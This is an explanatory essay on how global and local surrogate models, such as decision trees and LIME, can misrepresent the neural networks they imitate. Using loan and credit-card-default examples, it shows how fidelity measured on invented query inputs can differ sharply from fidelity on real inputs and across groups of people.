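# How surrogate explanations of neural networks mislead, and how the errors can be detected without the training data

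## Surrogate models and how their fidelity is measured

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The complicated model is often a neural network, whose workings nobody can understand just by inspecting it. The simple one may be a decision tree small enough to print on a page. People study the tree to learn what the network does, such as which facts about a loan applicant lead to a refusal. This works only to the extent that the tree behaves like the network, which is usually measured by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. Where they differ, someone reading the tree can form a false belief about what the network has learned.

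### Networks and trees

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers describing a case and returns an answer. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which answer it gives for each input. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through a fixed curve. This is often the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers on a set of past cases, the training data, are close to the known outcomes.

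An invented network with a single unit is enough to show the whole procedure. Its inputs are a loan applicant's yearly income in thousands and the number of late payments in the past year:

z = 0.1 × income − 1 × late payments − 2.5

The network predicts "repay" if z is above zero and "default" otherwise. An income of 45 with one late payment gives z = 1.0, which the logistic curve turns into 0.73, so the network predicts "repay". It is easy to see that this network gives each late payment as much weight as 10,000 of income.

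Real networks do not allow this, for three reasons given in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996). Even the networks of that time had hundreds or thousands of weights, too many to follow. Hidden layers also combine the features, so the effect of one feature depends on the values of others. And a single meaningful idea may be spread over many units, each of which also helps represent other ideas.

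A decision tree is easier to follow. It consists of tests, called splits, such as "income above 50?". Each result leads to another split or to a leaf, which holds the final answer. The depth of the tree is the largest number of splits on any path from the top to a leaf.

### Fitting the surrogate

The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, written for insurers who price car policies, describes how to build a surrogate in three steps: train the complicated model, obtain its predictions on a chosen dataset, and train a readable model with those predictions, rather than actual outcomes, as the target. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) contrasts surrogates, whose target is another model, with the toy models of natural science, which simplify some phenomenon in the world.

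For the loan network, the first task is to choose query inputs, the inputs that somebody feeds to the network to obtain answers. Suppose they are the sixteen combinations of four incomes with zero to three late payments. The network's answers are:

| Late payments | Income 20 | Income 40 | Income 60 | Income 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | default | repay | repay | repay |
| 1 | default | repay | repay | repay |
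| 2 | default | default | repay | repay |
| 3 | default | default | repay | repay |

Next comes the tree, g. Standard algorithms grow it from the top, each time choosing the split that best separates the answers. A common yardstick is information gain, the drop in uncertainty about the answer, measured in bits. With ten "repay" and six "default", the uncertainty at the start is 0.95 bits. A split at an income of 50 removes 0.55 of them, because every query above 50 got "repay". The best split on late payments removes only 0.05. So income goes on top, and repeating the procedure on what remains gives this tree:

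- Income above 50: repay.
- Income of 30 or less: default.
- Income between 30 and 50: repay with fewer than two late payments, otherwise default.

The surrogate tree has three splits, four leaves and a depth of three, and it matches the network on all sixteen queries. With a depth limit of two, one leaf would contain two answers of each kind, and the tree would match the network on only fourteen queries. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) formalize this trade-off between size and fidelity as choosing the surrogate g that minimizes L(g, f) + λR(g), where L measures how much g disagrees with the network f, R measures the size of g, and λ sets how heavily size is penalized.

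*On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) says that practitioners reading such a tree assume that features appearing high up and often are important in the original model, and that features directly above or below one another interact. Hall adds that there are few theoretical guarantees that the tree represents the model accurately. For example, a reader of the loan tree would conclude that late payments are irrelevant above an income of 50, but the network subtracts the same amount for a late payment at every income.

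### Fidelity, worked on ten applicants

The sixteen queries form a tidy grid, and real applicants do not arrive in grids. Let Q stand for the distribution of the query inputs and P for the distribution of the real inputs, those in the training data or those the network meets in use. Fidelity on real inputs is then

$$\mathrm{Fid}_P(g) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\,[\,f(x) = g(x)\,]$$

that is, the probability that network and surrogate agree on an input x drawn from P. With Q in place of P, the same formula gives fidelity on the queries, which is 100% for the loan tree. In practice one estimates either quantity by counting. Here are ten invented applicants from P, with what later happened to their loans:

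| Applicant | Income | Late payments | z | Network f | Tree g | Same answer? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 3.5 | repay | repay | yes | repaid |
| B | 45 | 1 | 1.0 | repay | repay | yes | repaid |
| C | 28 | 0 | 0.3 | repay | default | no | repaid |
| D | 20 | 0 | −0.5 | default | default | yes | repaid |
| E | 52 | 3 | −0.3 | default | repay | no | repaid |
| F | 40 | 2 | −0.5 | default | default | yes | defaulted |
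| G | 75 | 1 | 4.0 | repay | repay | yes | repaid |
| H | 33 | 1 | −0.2 | default | repay | no | repaid |
| I | 38 | 0 | 1.3 | repay | repay | yes | defaulted |
| J | 22 | 4 | −4.3 | default | default | yes | defaulted |

The two agree on seven of the ten applicants, so the estimate of Fid_P(g) is 70%. With only ten cases, this estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, and it would take about a thousand applicants to bring that below 1.5 points.

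One can also compute fidelity separately for each leaf. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the original model's prediction matches the leaf's. Three of the ten applicants have incomes above 50 and so reach the leaf that predicts "repay". The network predicts "repay" for two of them, so the leaf's fidelity is two thirds. Unlike the overall score, the leaf scores show which branches to distrust.

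### Fidelity is not accuracy

Accuracy compares a model's predictions with what happened. In the table, the network correctly predicts whether the applicant repays in six of the ten cases and the tree in seven, but the tree's prediction differs from the network's in three.

This can happen with real data too. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik fitted trees to networks on four problems. One problem was to recognize promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. On that problem, the tree matched the true label on 87.6% of test cases and the network's answer on only 85.7%.

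*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examines the opposite combination, high fidelity with poor accuracy. Its models predict quantities, so fidelity can't be measured by counting identical answers. The paper instead uses R², the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate accounts for. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate reached an R² of 0.92 against the network. Against the actual costs, the surrogate reached 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a plain linear model fitted directly to the costs. The gap between the two linear models is somewhat suspicious. If both were least-squares fits over the same inputs, a single linear correction could raise the network's R² against the actual costs from 0.87 to about 0.98, so part of the gap probably comes from details of training or sampling.

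Eshbaugh found the same distinction in a second experiment, with a network trained on house prices in middle-income districts. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in those districts and in the richest ones, but it predicted prices worse than the network in the middle-income districts and better in the richest. Fidelity is therefore useful for judging whether a surrogate explains the network, but not whether it explains house prices.

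### TREPAN and its successors

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm, from the mid-1990s, set the pattern for much of the later work. Most earlier methods searched for rules inside the network, which limited them to particular architectures or training methods. TREPAN treats the network as an oracle that it can query with any input, so it works with any classifier.

TREPAN labels the training cases with the network's answers and generates further queries where necessary, such as deep in the tree, where an ordinary algorithm has few cases left on which to base a split. It expands the node with the most potential for improvement, measured as reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node. With trees of at most fifteen splits, fidelity on test cases was 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for protein-coding DNA, 95.9% for votes in the US Congress and 85.7% for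 promoters.

Craven considers it reasonable to draw queries uniformly from the whole input space if the goal is a description that is equally good everywhere. But a small tree usually cannot be good everywhere, so TREPAN concentrates on the regions where real cases lie. It models the distribution of each feature from the training data and draws its queries from that model. Craven measures fidelity on real cases that were not used in the extraction, so that the estimate is unbiased and each kind of case counts as often as it occurs in the world.

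Trees remain in use alongside rule lists and sparse linear models. The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue page *Global Surrogates* lists ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients), RuleFit (which produces rules) and model distillation (the general name for training one model on another's outputs). Vidal and Ferry also describe surrogates that match the original on every possible input. Methods for building these exist for ensembles of decision trees, though even checking whether one tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard (no known method is fast in all cases). Most surrogates in common use only approximate the original on a finite set of inputs.

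All of these are global surrogates, meaning that one simple model approximates the network over its whole range of inputs. A local surrogate approximates the network only near a single case. The best-known method, LIME (2016), samples inputs, gives more weight to those close to the case, and fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on them. The coefficients serve as an explanation of the network's output for that case.

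Local surrogates can also have low fidelity. Hall applied LIME to a model built from many small trees, and for a case where that model's output was 0.30, the surrogate's was 0.47. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the local fidelity of linear and ordinary tree surrogates drops sharply as the network grows more complex, while that of a tree with gradual splits drops much less. Fidelity scores also depend on the inputs used to compute them. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures local fidelity as the root-mean-square difference between the two models' predicted probabilities on 50,000 synthetic query inputs around the case. Hall warns that the samples LIME generates can include many that resemble no real case.

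### When the training data is missing

TREPAN needs the training data to build its queries, and measuring its fidelity requires real cases that were not used in the extraction. Often neither is available. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) give privacy and safety as reasons, and take most of their examples from banking and medicine, including a network that predicts credit card default. The data may also no longer exist. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, forbids keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires, so a network can still be in use after its training data have been deleted. A company may also treat its data as a trade secret, and a bank that buys a scoring model does not receive the supplier's customer files.

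An outsider without the training data can still have one of two kinds of access to the network. With queries only, which Vidal and Ferry call black-box access, the outsider can submit inputs and see the network's answers, as a customer of an online service does. With white-box access, the outsider also has the network's weights and can inspect its internal calculations.

Either kind of access is enough to fit a tree to the network's outputs on made-up inputs. Marton and colleagues did this for comparison, drawing 10,000 points from a uniform distribution, a normal distribution, or a random mix of several distributions. Using more points did not raise fidelity on the real data. Either kind of access also allows anyone to compute Fid_Q as precisely as they like, but not Fid_P, which requires inputs drawn from P, and none are available. The weights may still contain some information about P,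 since training on inputs from P shaped them. Marton and colleagues build on that possibility with the I-Net, a second neural network that takes the weights as input and outputs a surrogate without querying the original network.

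## The credit card default case

Marton and colleagues trained a network to predict credit card default, then fitted a small decision tree as a surrogate, using the network's predictions on randomly generated queries. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the queries but on only 25.3% of real clients. They could compute the second figure because they had the client data. Someone without that data would have seen only a fairly high score and a tree with an odd rule at the top.

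### The clients and the network

The data describe 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan in 2005. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) lists 23 features. Five are the credit limit, sex, education, marital status and age. The other eighteen are the repayment status, the amount of the bill and the amount the client paid for each of the six months from April to September. A repayment status of −1 means the client paid on time, 1 means a delay of one month, and so on up to 9 for nine months or more. The task is to predict whether a client will default in the following month. In the data, 6,636 clients (22.1%) did.

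Repayment status helps predict default. About 78% of all clients avoided default, but Marton and colleagues found that the figure was only about 29% among clients whose latest payment was at least three months late. One would therefore expect a network trained on these data to use repayment status.

The network in the 2022 preprint by Marton and colleagues has one hidden layer of 128 units. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and kept 10% of the clients, or 3,000 people, as a test split. Their procedure also rebalances the training data whenever the rarer outcome makes up less than a quarter of cases, as default does here. The network was right about 78.3% of the test clients. That is hardly better than predicting "No Default" for everyone, which would be right for 77.9% of the whole dataset.

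### A tree fitted to invented clients

Marton and colleagues invented 10,000 clients for the queries. For each feature, they picked a family of distributions at random (uniform, normal, gamma, beta or Poisson), drew some values with each of two randomly chosen sets of parameters, and rescaled the combined values to run from 0 to 1.

They fitted the tree with CART, a standard algorithm, and limited its depth to three. CART chose each split to reduce the Gini impurity as much as possible, rather than the uncertainty in bits used for the loan tree. With two possible answers, the impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs that received one of the answers. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 when all the answers are the same.

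The first split in the resulting tree tests whether the client paid more than 373,000 New Taiwan dollars (roughly 11,500 US dollars at the time) in a particular month. The tree splits further on the "more" side, but every leaf there predicts "No Default". The tree therefore predicts that anyone who made such a payment will not default, whatever their repayment history.

The month of this payment is not entirely clear. In their introduction, Marton and colleagues call it the payment of the last month, which would be September, but in the case study they place it six months ago, which would be April. The dataset lists the months backwards, so April's payment is the last column, which may explain the slip. The argument is the same for either month.

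Payments of this size are extremely rare. In April, half the clients paid 1,500 or less, 95% paid less than 17,400, and the largest payment was 528,666. On the scale from 0 to 1, the threshold is therefore at about 0.71, while 95% of the clients are below 0.04. Marton and colleagues count six clients above the threshold, 29,928 in the leaf at the far left of the tree, and seven for whom the tree predicts "No Default". If all these counts cover the same 30,000 people, subtraction gives the rest:

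| Where the client ends up | Clients | Tree's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Payment above 373,000 | 6 | No Default |
| Leaf at the far left | 29,928 | Default |
| Other leaves | 65 | Default |
| Other leaves | 1 | No Default |

So the tree predicts default for 29,993 of 30,000 clients.

### How a reader arrives at a false belief

Suppose an auditor has the network, the queries and the tree, but no client data. The auditor might reason as follows:

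1. The tree agrees with the network on 82.7% of inputs.
2. A tree that agrees with the network this often describes how the network decides.
3. The tree predicts "No Default" after a large payment without using the repayment history.
4. So the network ignores the repayment history of clients who made a large payment.

The word "inputs" in the opening premise is ambiguous. The premise is true of the queries (Q), but that gives no reason to think that the tree describes what the network does with real clients (P). A premise about real clients would support that conclusion, but it is false, since the figure for them is 25.3%. The argument seems to work only because the reader does not notice the switch from queries to real clients.

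Premise 2 is also doubtful, because even a tree that agreed with the network on nearly every real client could use a different rule. Readers may well also generalize the conclusion beyond what the tree supports, from "ignores repayment history after a large payment" to "ignores repayment history".

Marton and colleagues give two other reasons to distrust the rule. They find it counter-intuitive to predict "No Default" without looking at previous defaults, and they note that only six clients fall under the rule, all of whom avoided default. Neither reason shows whether the network follows the rule. Networks can learn counter-intuitive rules, and finding such rules is one reason for building a surrogate. The six clients' outcomes are evidence about the rule's accuracy, not its fidelity to the network.

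The low fidelity does not prove that the network uses repayment history, either. A network's predictions could differ from this tree's for most clients without depending on their repayment history. That is unlikely, given how informative repayment status is, but the direct test would be to change only a client's repayment status and see whether the network's prediction changes.

### False rules and irrelevant rules

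The rule about large payments causes almost none of the disagreement, though it attracts attention because it is at the top of the tree and sounds wrong. Even if the network predicted "Default" for all six clients above the threshold, reversing the rule would raise fidelity over the 30,000 clients by only 0.02 percentage points.

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the leaf at the far left, which is marked "Default". The network predicts "No Default" for about three quarters of real clients, and the tree sends almost all of them to this leaf. Marton and colleagues report how many clients land there, but in their introduction they single out the rule about large payments as the misconception.

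That rule may well be true of the network. It means that the network predicts "No Default" for every input with a payment above 373,000, so a single such input that the network labels "Default" would refute it. Marton and colleagues do not report such an input. They report that none of the six real clients defaulted, but they do not report the network's predictions for those clients.

It helps to write a rule as "if x is in region R, the network answers a". The rule is false if the network gives some other answer somewhere in R. It is irrelevant if real inputs almost never fall in R, that is, if P(R) is close to zero. These are separate properties:

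- For the rule about large payments, P(R) is 6 in 30,000, or 0.02%. Nobody has shown the rule to be false, but it is certainly irrelevant to nearly all clients.
- For the "Default" leaf, P(R) is 99.8%, and the network gives a different answer for about three quarters of the clients in it. This rule is false, and it matters for almost everybody.

Anyone with access to the network can check whether a rule is false by inventing inputs in R and looking for a counterexample. Checking whether the rule is irrelevant requires some knowledge of real clients, but not necessarily the training data. A rough idea of how much people usually pay on a credit card would be enough to make somebody suspicious of a threshold of 373,000.

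Marton and colleagues argue that a surrogate should match the network where many real cases lie, and that its behaviour on inputs that never occur matters less. By their standard, the worst thing about the rule on large payments is its position at the top of the tree. Hall says practitioners read trees from the top down, and someone who did so here would take the size of one month's payment to be the main factor in the network's predictions.

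A tree fitted to real clients would not have started with this split. The network predicts "Default" for about a quarter of them, so the Gini impurity before any split is about 0.378. Separating six clients from the other 29,994 lowers it by at most 0.0002, whatever the network predicts for the six. The split came first only because it helped sort the invented clients.

### Kinds of misconception

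A misconception here is something false that a reader comes to believe about what the network has learned by reading a surrogate. From the credit card tree, a reader could conclude that the network predicts default for nearly everyone, which is false because the "Default" leaf is wrong about most of its clients. The reader could also conclude that very large payments are central to the network's decisions, which would be a misconception even if the tree's rule about those payments held without exception.

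A surrogate can mislead readers in two ways. A missed-region error occurs when the surrogate disagrees with the network on real inputs because the queries hardly covered them, as happened with the credit card tree. A wrong-feature error occurs when the surrogate agrees with the network on real inputs but uses different features or a different rule. For example, clients with a large bill in August often have a large one in September. If the network relied on the September bill, a tree that tested the August bill might still match most of the network's answers, but readers would be wrong about which bill mattered.

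Low fidelity on real inputs reveals a missed-region error but not a wrong-feature error, because a surrogate with a wrong-feature error has high fidelity.

### The score of a constant answer

Marton and colleagues correctly describe 25.3% as worse than a random guess, since a coin toss would agree with the network half the time. The constant surrogate is a more demanding comparison. It gives the network's most common answer to every input, so it contains no information about any feature. A surrogate that agrees with the network no more often than this has not been shown to capture anything about how the network tells one client from another.

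The paper does not give the constant surrogate's score for this network, but one can derive it from the tree. Let d be the share of real clients for whom the network predicts "Default". Always answering "Default" would then have a fidelity of d, and always answering "No Default" would have a fidelity of 1 − d. The tree answers "Default" for all but seven clients, so its own fidelity is almost exactly d. Therefore

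$$d \approx 0.253 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - d \approx 0.747$$

The constant surrogate always predicts "No Default" and matches the network's prediction about 74.7% of the time, nearly three times as often as the tree.

Marton and colleagues measured fidelity on the 3,000 test clients, while the leaf counts cover all 30,000, but this makes little difference. Even if all seven exceptions were in the test split, they could change the tree's fidelity by only 7/3,000, or 0.23 percentage points, so the constant surrogate's score on the test clients is between 74.4% and 75.0%. An estimate for all 30,000 clients also has a standard error of about 0.8 points from sampling, if the test split was random.

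Other results for the same network fit this calculation closely. In the preprint, Marton and colleagues list two surrogates from an earlier version of the I-Net that scored 74.73% and 25.27%. The scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one surrogate always predicted "No Default" and the other always predicted "Default". They also correspond to whole numbers of test clients, 2,242 and 758. Another set of surrogates, fitted to uniformly distributed queries, averaged 74.73% over ten trials with a standard deviation of zero, so they too probably gave every client the same prediction.

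The network gives different answers for different clients. If it labels 758 of the 3,000 test clients "Default" and classifies about 78.3% of all 3,000 correctly, and if the test split has the usual share of defaulters, it correctly flags about 385 of roughly 660 defaulters. An explanation of the network should give some idea of how it identifies these defaulters, but the constant surrogate gives none.

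Ordinary decision trees fitted to uniform queries averaged 74.76% on this network. That is far above 25.3%, but only 0.03 points above the constant surrogate, a difference of about one client in 3,000. Even the I-Net's tree, at 75.8%, beats the constant surrogate by only about one point.

The 82.7% agreement on the queries needs a similar comparison. If the network gave the same answer to 80% of the queries, a tree that agreed with it on 82.7% would have captured very little of its behavior. Anybody who can query the network can check this, because the check requires only the network's answers.

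### How unusual the tree was

The tree in the case study was unusually bad. Marton and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, choosing new distributions each time, and the average fidelity on the test clients was 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. At most one of the ten trees can have scored as low as 25.3%, because two such scores would have made the standard deviation about 22 points even if the other eight trees had all scored the same.

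So the method usually does not fail this badly, but its average is still below the constant surrogate's 74.7%. Someone who got a bad tree could not necessarily have told from its score on the queries. The preprint contains two more surrogates of the same network, also fitted to queries from randomly chosen distributions. Both are soft decision trees, in which each split assigns a probability to each branch instead of choosing one. One tree uses a single feature at each split and the other uses all 23.

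| Surrogate | Fidelity on queries | Fidelity on real clients |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, one feature per split | 67.1% | 25.3% |
| Ordinary decision tree | 82.7% | 25.3% |
| Soft tree, all features | 90% | 25% |

The scores on real clients match those from answering "Default" nearly every time. Higher scores on the queries were not associated with higher scores on real clients.

The soft tree with one feature per split also has a branch that always predicts "No Default" without using repayment status. But it assigns clients to that branch by the size of their bill three months earlier, while the ordinary tree uses the size of a payment. An auditor who fitted both trees would have two different accounts of when the network disregards a client's repayment history, and could see that they differed without any client data.

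## Why fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it

Fidelity is an average over a set of inputs, so the same surrogate can score very differently on different sets. The credit card tree, for example, agreed with the network on 82.7% of the queries but 25.3% of real clients. The size of a missed-region error like this one depends on how much the queries differ from the real inputs and on the surrogate, since a small tree may ignore a region even when some queries fall there.

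### A limit on the gap between the two scores

Let D be the set of inputs on which the network and the surrogate give different answers. Q(D) is the share of queries that fall in D, and P(D) is the share of real inputs that do. D is the same in both cases, so any difference between the two shares comes from how the queries and the real inputs are distributed.

The total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event A:

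$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A \,|P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the loan example, four of the ten applicants had no late payments, three had one, and one each had two, three and four. The queries had zero, one, two and three late payments equally often, and never four. The applicants and queries differ most on the event "zero, one or four late payments", which covers 80% of the applicants and 50% of the queries. The distance is therefore 0.30 for this feature alone, and including income cannot reduce it.

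D is also an event, so P(D) and Q(D) cannot differ by more than the distance:

$$P(D) \le Q(D) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The credit card tree disagreed with the network on 17.3% of queries and 74.7% of real clients. The distance between the distributions of queries and real clients was therefore at least 0.747 − 0.173 = 0.574, with a sampling error of about 0.01. It was probably larger, because the two distributions may differ more on some event other than D.

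A single feature gives a higher figure for uniform queries. After rescaling, 95% of real clients have an April payment below 0.04, but only 4% of uniform queries do, so the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.91. With a distance that large, the inequality allows almost any fidelity on real clients, so it doesn't predict a low score. Trees fitted to uniform queries agreed with the network on about 74.8% of real clients, far more than the 25.3% for the tree in the case study.

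A small distance, on the other hand, guarantees that fidelity on real inputs is not much lower than on the queries. If a surrogate has 95% fidelity on the queries and the distance is 0.05, its fidelity on real inputs is at least 90%. Tightening this bound requires knowing more about the network and the surrogate, because D, the set of inputs on which they disagree, could be exactly the set of inputs that are more common in reality than among the queries.

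### Real inputs in a small part of the query space

Suppose that all real inputs lie in a region R that receives a share q of the queries, and that within R they are spread in the same way as the queries. Let e be the disagreement rate on all queries. In the worst case, every disagreement lies inside R, so

$$P(D) = \frac{Q(D \cap R)}{q} \le \frac{e}{q}$$

with a maximum of 100%. If a surrogate disagrees with the network on 2% of queries and R receives 5% of them, the surrogate could be wrong about 40% of real inputs. If R receives only 2%, it could be wrong about all of them. The total variation distance in this setting is 1 − q, so in the 5% case the earlier inequality would allow disagreement on up to 97% of real inputs, a much weaker limit than 40%. But e/q is a valid limit only if the real inputs are spread as assumed. If they cluster in one corner of R, the disagreement could be higher.

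With many features, q can be tiny even when no single feature looks unusual. Suppose there are 23 features, as in the credit card data, and real inputs fall within half the range of each. They then fill (1/2)²³ of the space, or 1 part in 8,388,608, and the chance that even one of 10,000 uniform queries lands there is roughly 1 in 840. If real inputs instead fell within 90% of each range, they would fill 8.9% of the space, and nearly 900 of the queries would be expected to land there.

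The halved ranges matter less if the network uses few of its features. If it depended on only three, about 1,250 of the 10,000 queries would fall in the right half of all three ranges, and their other twenty values would not matter. But real features tend to be correlated, as the August and September bills are, so real clients fill only part of the region that their separate ranges span.

### Why a small tree misses such a region first

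A tree can miss a region that contains queries, because the tree-growing algorithm weights every query equally. Suppose the network answers "default" in a region with 0.5% of the queries and "repay" all around it. Marking off this region would raise fidelity on the queries by at most half a percentage point and might take several splits, one for each side. A tree of depth three has at most seven splits. If one split elsewhere could correct the answer for 10% of the queries, the algorithm would normally make that split first. The resulting tree would have high fidelity on the queries even if the small region contained most of the real inputs.

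A larger tree has enough splits for both. If it grows until each leaf contains only one kind of answer, it will mark off the small region too, provided some queries fell there. If none did, extra splits do not help.

Marton and colleagues illustrated the problem using a network with only two inputs, so they could draw its decision boundary, the line where its predicted class changes. They trained the network on randomly generated data. Many of the data points were in the bottom left corner, where the network assigned them to Class 0, and few or none were at the top right. A tree fitted with the training data reproduced the boundary well, including in the corner. The trees fitted to invented queries reproduced a large area towards the top but missed the corner.

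The best of these trees had a fidelity of 36.2% on the real data, although a surrogate that always gave the network's more common answer on those data would have scored at least 50%. The I-Net's tree scored 99.8%. It left out the top right instead, where there was almost no data.

The likely cause here is that the trees used their few splits on the larger area. High dimension cannot be the cause, because with two features, even a corner covering 1% of the square would receive about 100 of 10,000 uniform queries. The shortage of splits would also explain why Marton and colleagues gained nothing from more queries, since ten times as many would put ten times as many points in the corner but also everywhere else. The experiment is a single illustration, though, so it cannot show how often this happens.

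Marton and colleagues argue that the choice of queries matters less for more complex surrogates, which are less likely to leave out important regions. Their averages over eight real datasets support this only in part. They compared ordinary trees with soft trees that use every feature at each split:

| Source of the queries | Ordinary trees | Soft trees |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen distributions | 73.2% | 76.1% |
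| Uniform distribution | 72.8% | 82.8% |
| Normal distribution | 59.7% | 51.3% |

The soft trees did better than the ordinary trees with two kinds of queries and worse with the third. On the credit card network, soft trees fitted to uniform queries averaged 38.8%, about half the ordinary trees' score. A more complex surrogate can represent more regions, but the added complexity provides no information about where the real inputs are.

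### Differences between groups of people

Even when measured on real inputs, a fidelity score is an average, and fidelity can be much lower for some groups of people than for others. The limit e/q applies here too, with q as the group's share of the population. If a surrogate has 95% fidelity overall and a group makes up 5% of the population, the surrogate could disagree with the network on every member of that group.

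Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such differences in four datasets. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, fitted surrogates on separate data, and computed how far fidelity for the worst-off group fell below the overall average. The table gives their results for the neural networks, in percentage points. The additive model is a surrogate that sums a separate curve for each feature.

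| What the network predicts | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Small tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 2, by sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The large gaps are mostly in the bar exam data, which has five groups, and the worst of five groups tends to be further from the average than the worse of two. For income, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but the worse group was only 6.9 points below average. These figures imply that the better group made up about a third of the people, which matches the share of women in this dataset. So men, the larger group, had the less faithful explanations.

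Balagopalan and colleagues also found that surrogates with fewer features often had larger fidelity gaps, as one would expect if simple surrogates fit some regions at the expense of others. Oversampling the smaller groups when fitting the trees did not reliably help. In the intensive care data, the gaps fell to at most 0.6 points when the models used only features that revealed little about a patient's sex.

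Such gaps can also make a network look fairer than it is. Suppose a network approves 70% of men and 50% of women, and its surrogate approves 65% and 60%. The surrogate's approval rates differ by 5 percentage points, while the network's differ by 20. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the error in this difference equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups, which here are −5 and +10 points. These averages count the direction of each error, so a surrogate that disagrees with the network equally often for both groups can still misstate the difference.

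Fidelity gaps between groups can persist regardless of a group's share of the training data. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of group size with simulated data and LIME. Cutting one group's share from 50% to 5% left the gap at 0.19 points for a neural network that did not use group membership. Research described in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, had attributed the lower fidelity of explanations for minority patients to small group size.

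Which members were missing mattered more. Mhasawade and colleagues removed people from one group's training data until it covered only 20% of the range found in the test data. For a network that used group membership, the gap rose from 0.18 to 4.46 points. The largest gap, 27.63 points, arose when the relationship between the features and the outcome differed strongly between the groups. These results come from artificial data with a few variables, but they suggest that adding more people from a group will help little if they all resemble the ones already there.

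Later work has found group differences in other kinds of explanation. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) applied six explanation methods to five language models and compared the quality of the explanations for male and female inputs. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, quality measure and random seed, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In 54.8% of all combinations, the difference was also considerable. These percentages are probably higher than they would be in most applications, because the models' task in two of the four datasets was to identify gender.

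Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied language models that turn numerical explanations into prose for readers such as people who have been refused credit. The models made plausible but false statements about certain feature values. Since some of those values were more common in certain groups, members of those groups received less faithful explanations. These differences disappeared with a more faithful language model. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, propose a measure of how stable, rather than how faithful, explanations are in each group.

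### Local surrogates and their neighbourhoods

A local surrogate only has to match the network near one case, but someone still has to decide which inputs count as near. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods all fit a simple model to the network around a case, but differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. For example, LIME switches features on and off, while SmoothGrad adds random noise to them.

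Han and colleagues proved that no local surrogate is best for every neighbourhood, a result they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let G be the set of allowed surrogates, such as all linear models, and let ℓ measure the error at an input x. The distance between the network and G is the largest error of the surrogate whose largest error is smallest:

$$d(f,G) = \min_{g \in G}\; \max_x\; \ell(f,g,x)$$

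By this definition, every surrogate in G has an error of at least d(f,G) on some input. Even if a surrogate fits one neighbourhood well, its largest error will be at least d(f,G) in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

For example, let f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 2, and let the surrogates be straight lines. The line 2x − 1, meant to explain f at x = 1, touches the curve there and is within 0.01 of it from 0.9 to 1.1, but it is off by 1 at 0 and 2. The line with the smallest maximum error over the whole range is never off by more than 0.5, but it is off by that much at x = 1.

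If the network is itself linear, d(f,G) is zero and a single linear surrogate can match it on every input. For other networks, the theorem guarantees only that the surrogate is inaccurate on at least one input, so its average score may still be high. The neighbourhood in the proof may consist mostly of inputs on which the surrogate is accurate, or of inputs that have no practical interest.

Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy and used several methods to identify the least important features for 100 test cases. They then changed those features and recorded how much the prediction moved. A good method should pick features that make little difference. LIME and four other methods did best when the researchers set the features to zero, but SmoothGrad and a related method did best when they added random noise instead. The ranking thus depended on the test inputs,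 so a benchmark can favour a method simply by changing inputs in the same way the method does.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study explanations that describe a network at a single point. They start with all the functions the network might be, given its output at that point, and call an explanation informative if it narrows them to a less complex set. Complexity here is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. If the network could be any smooth function, its slope at one point is not informative, because a function with that slope can still do almost anything elsewhere.

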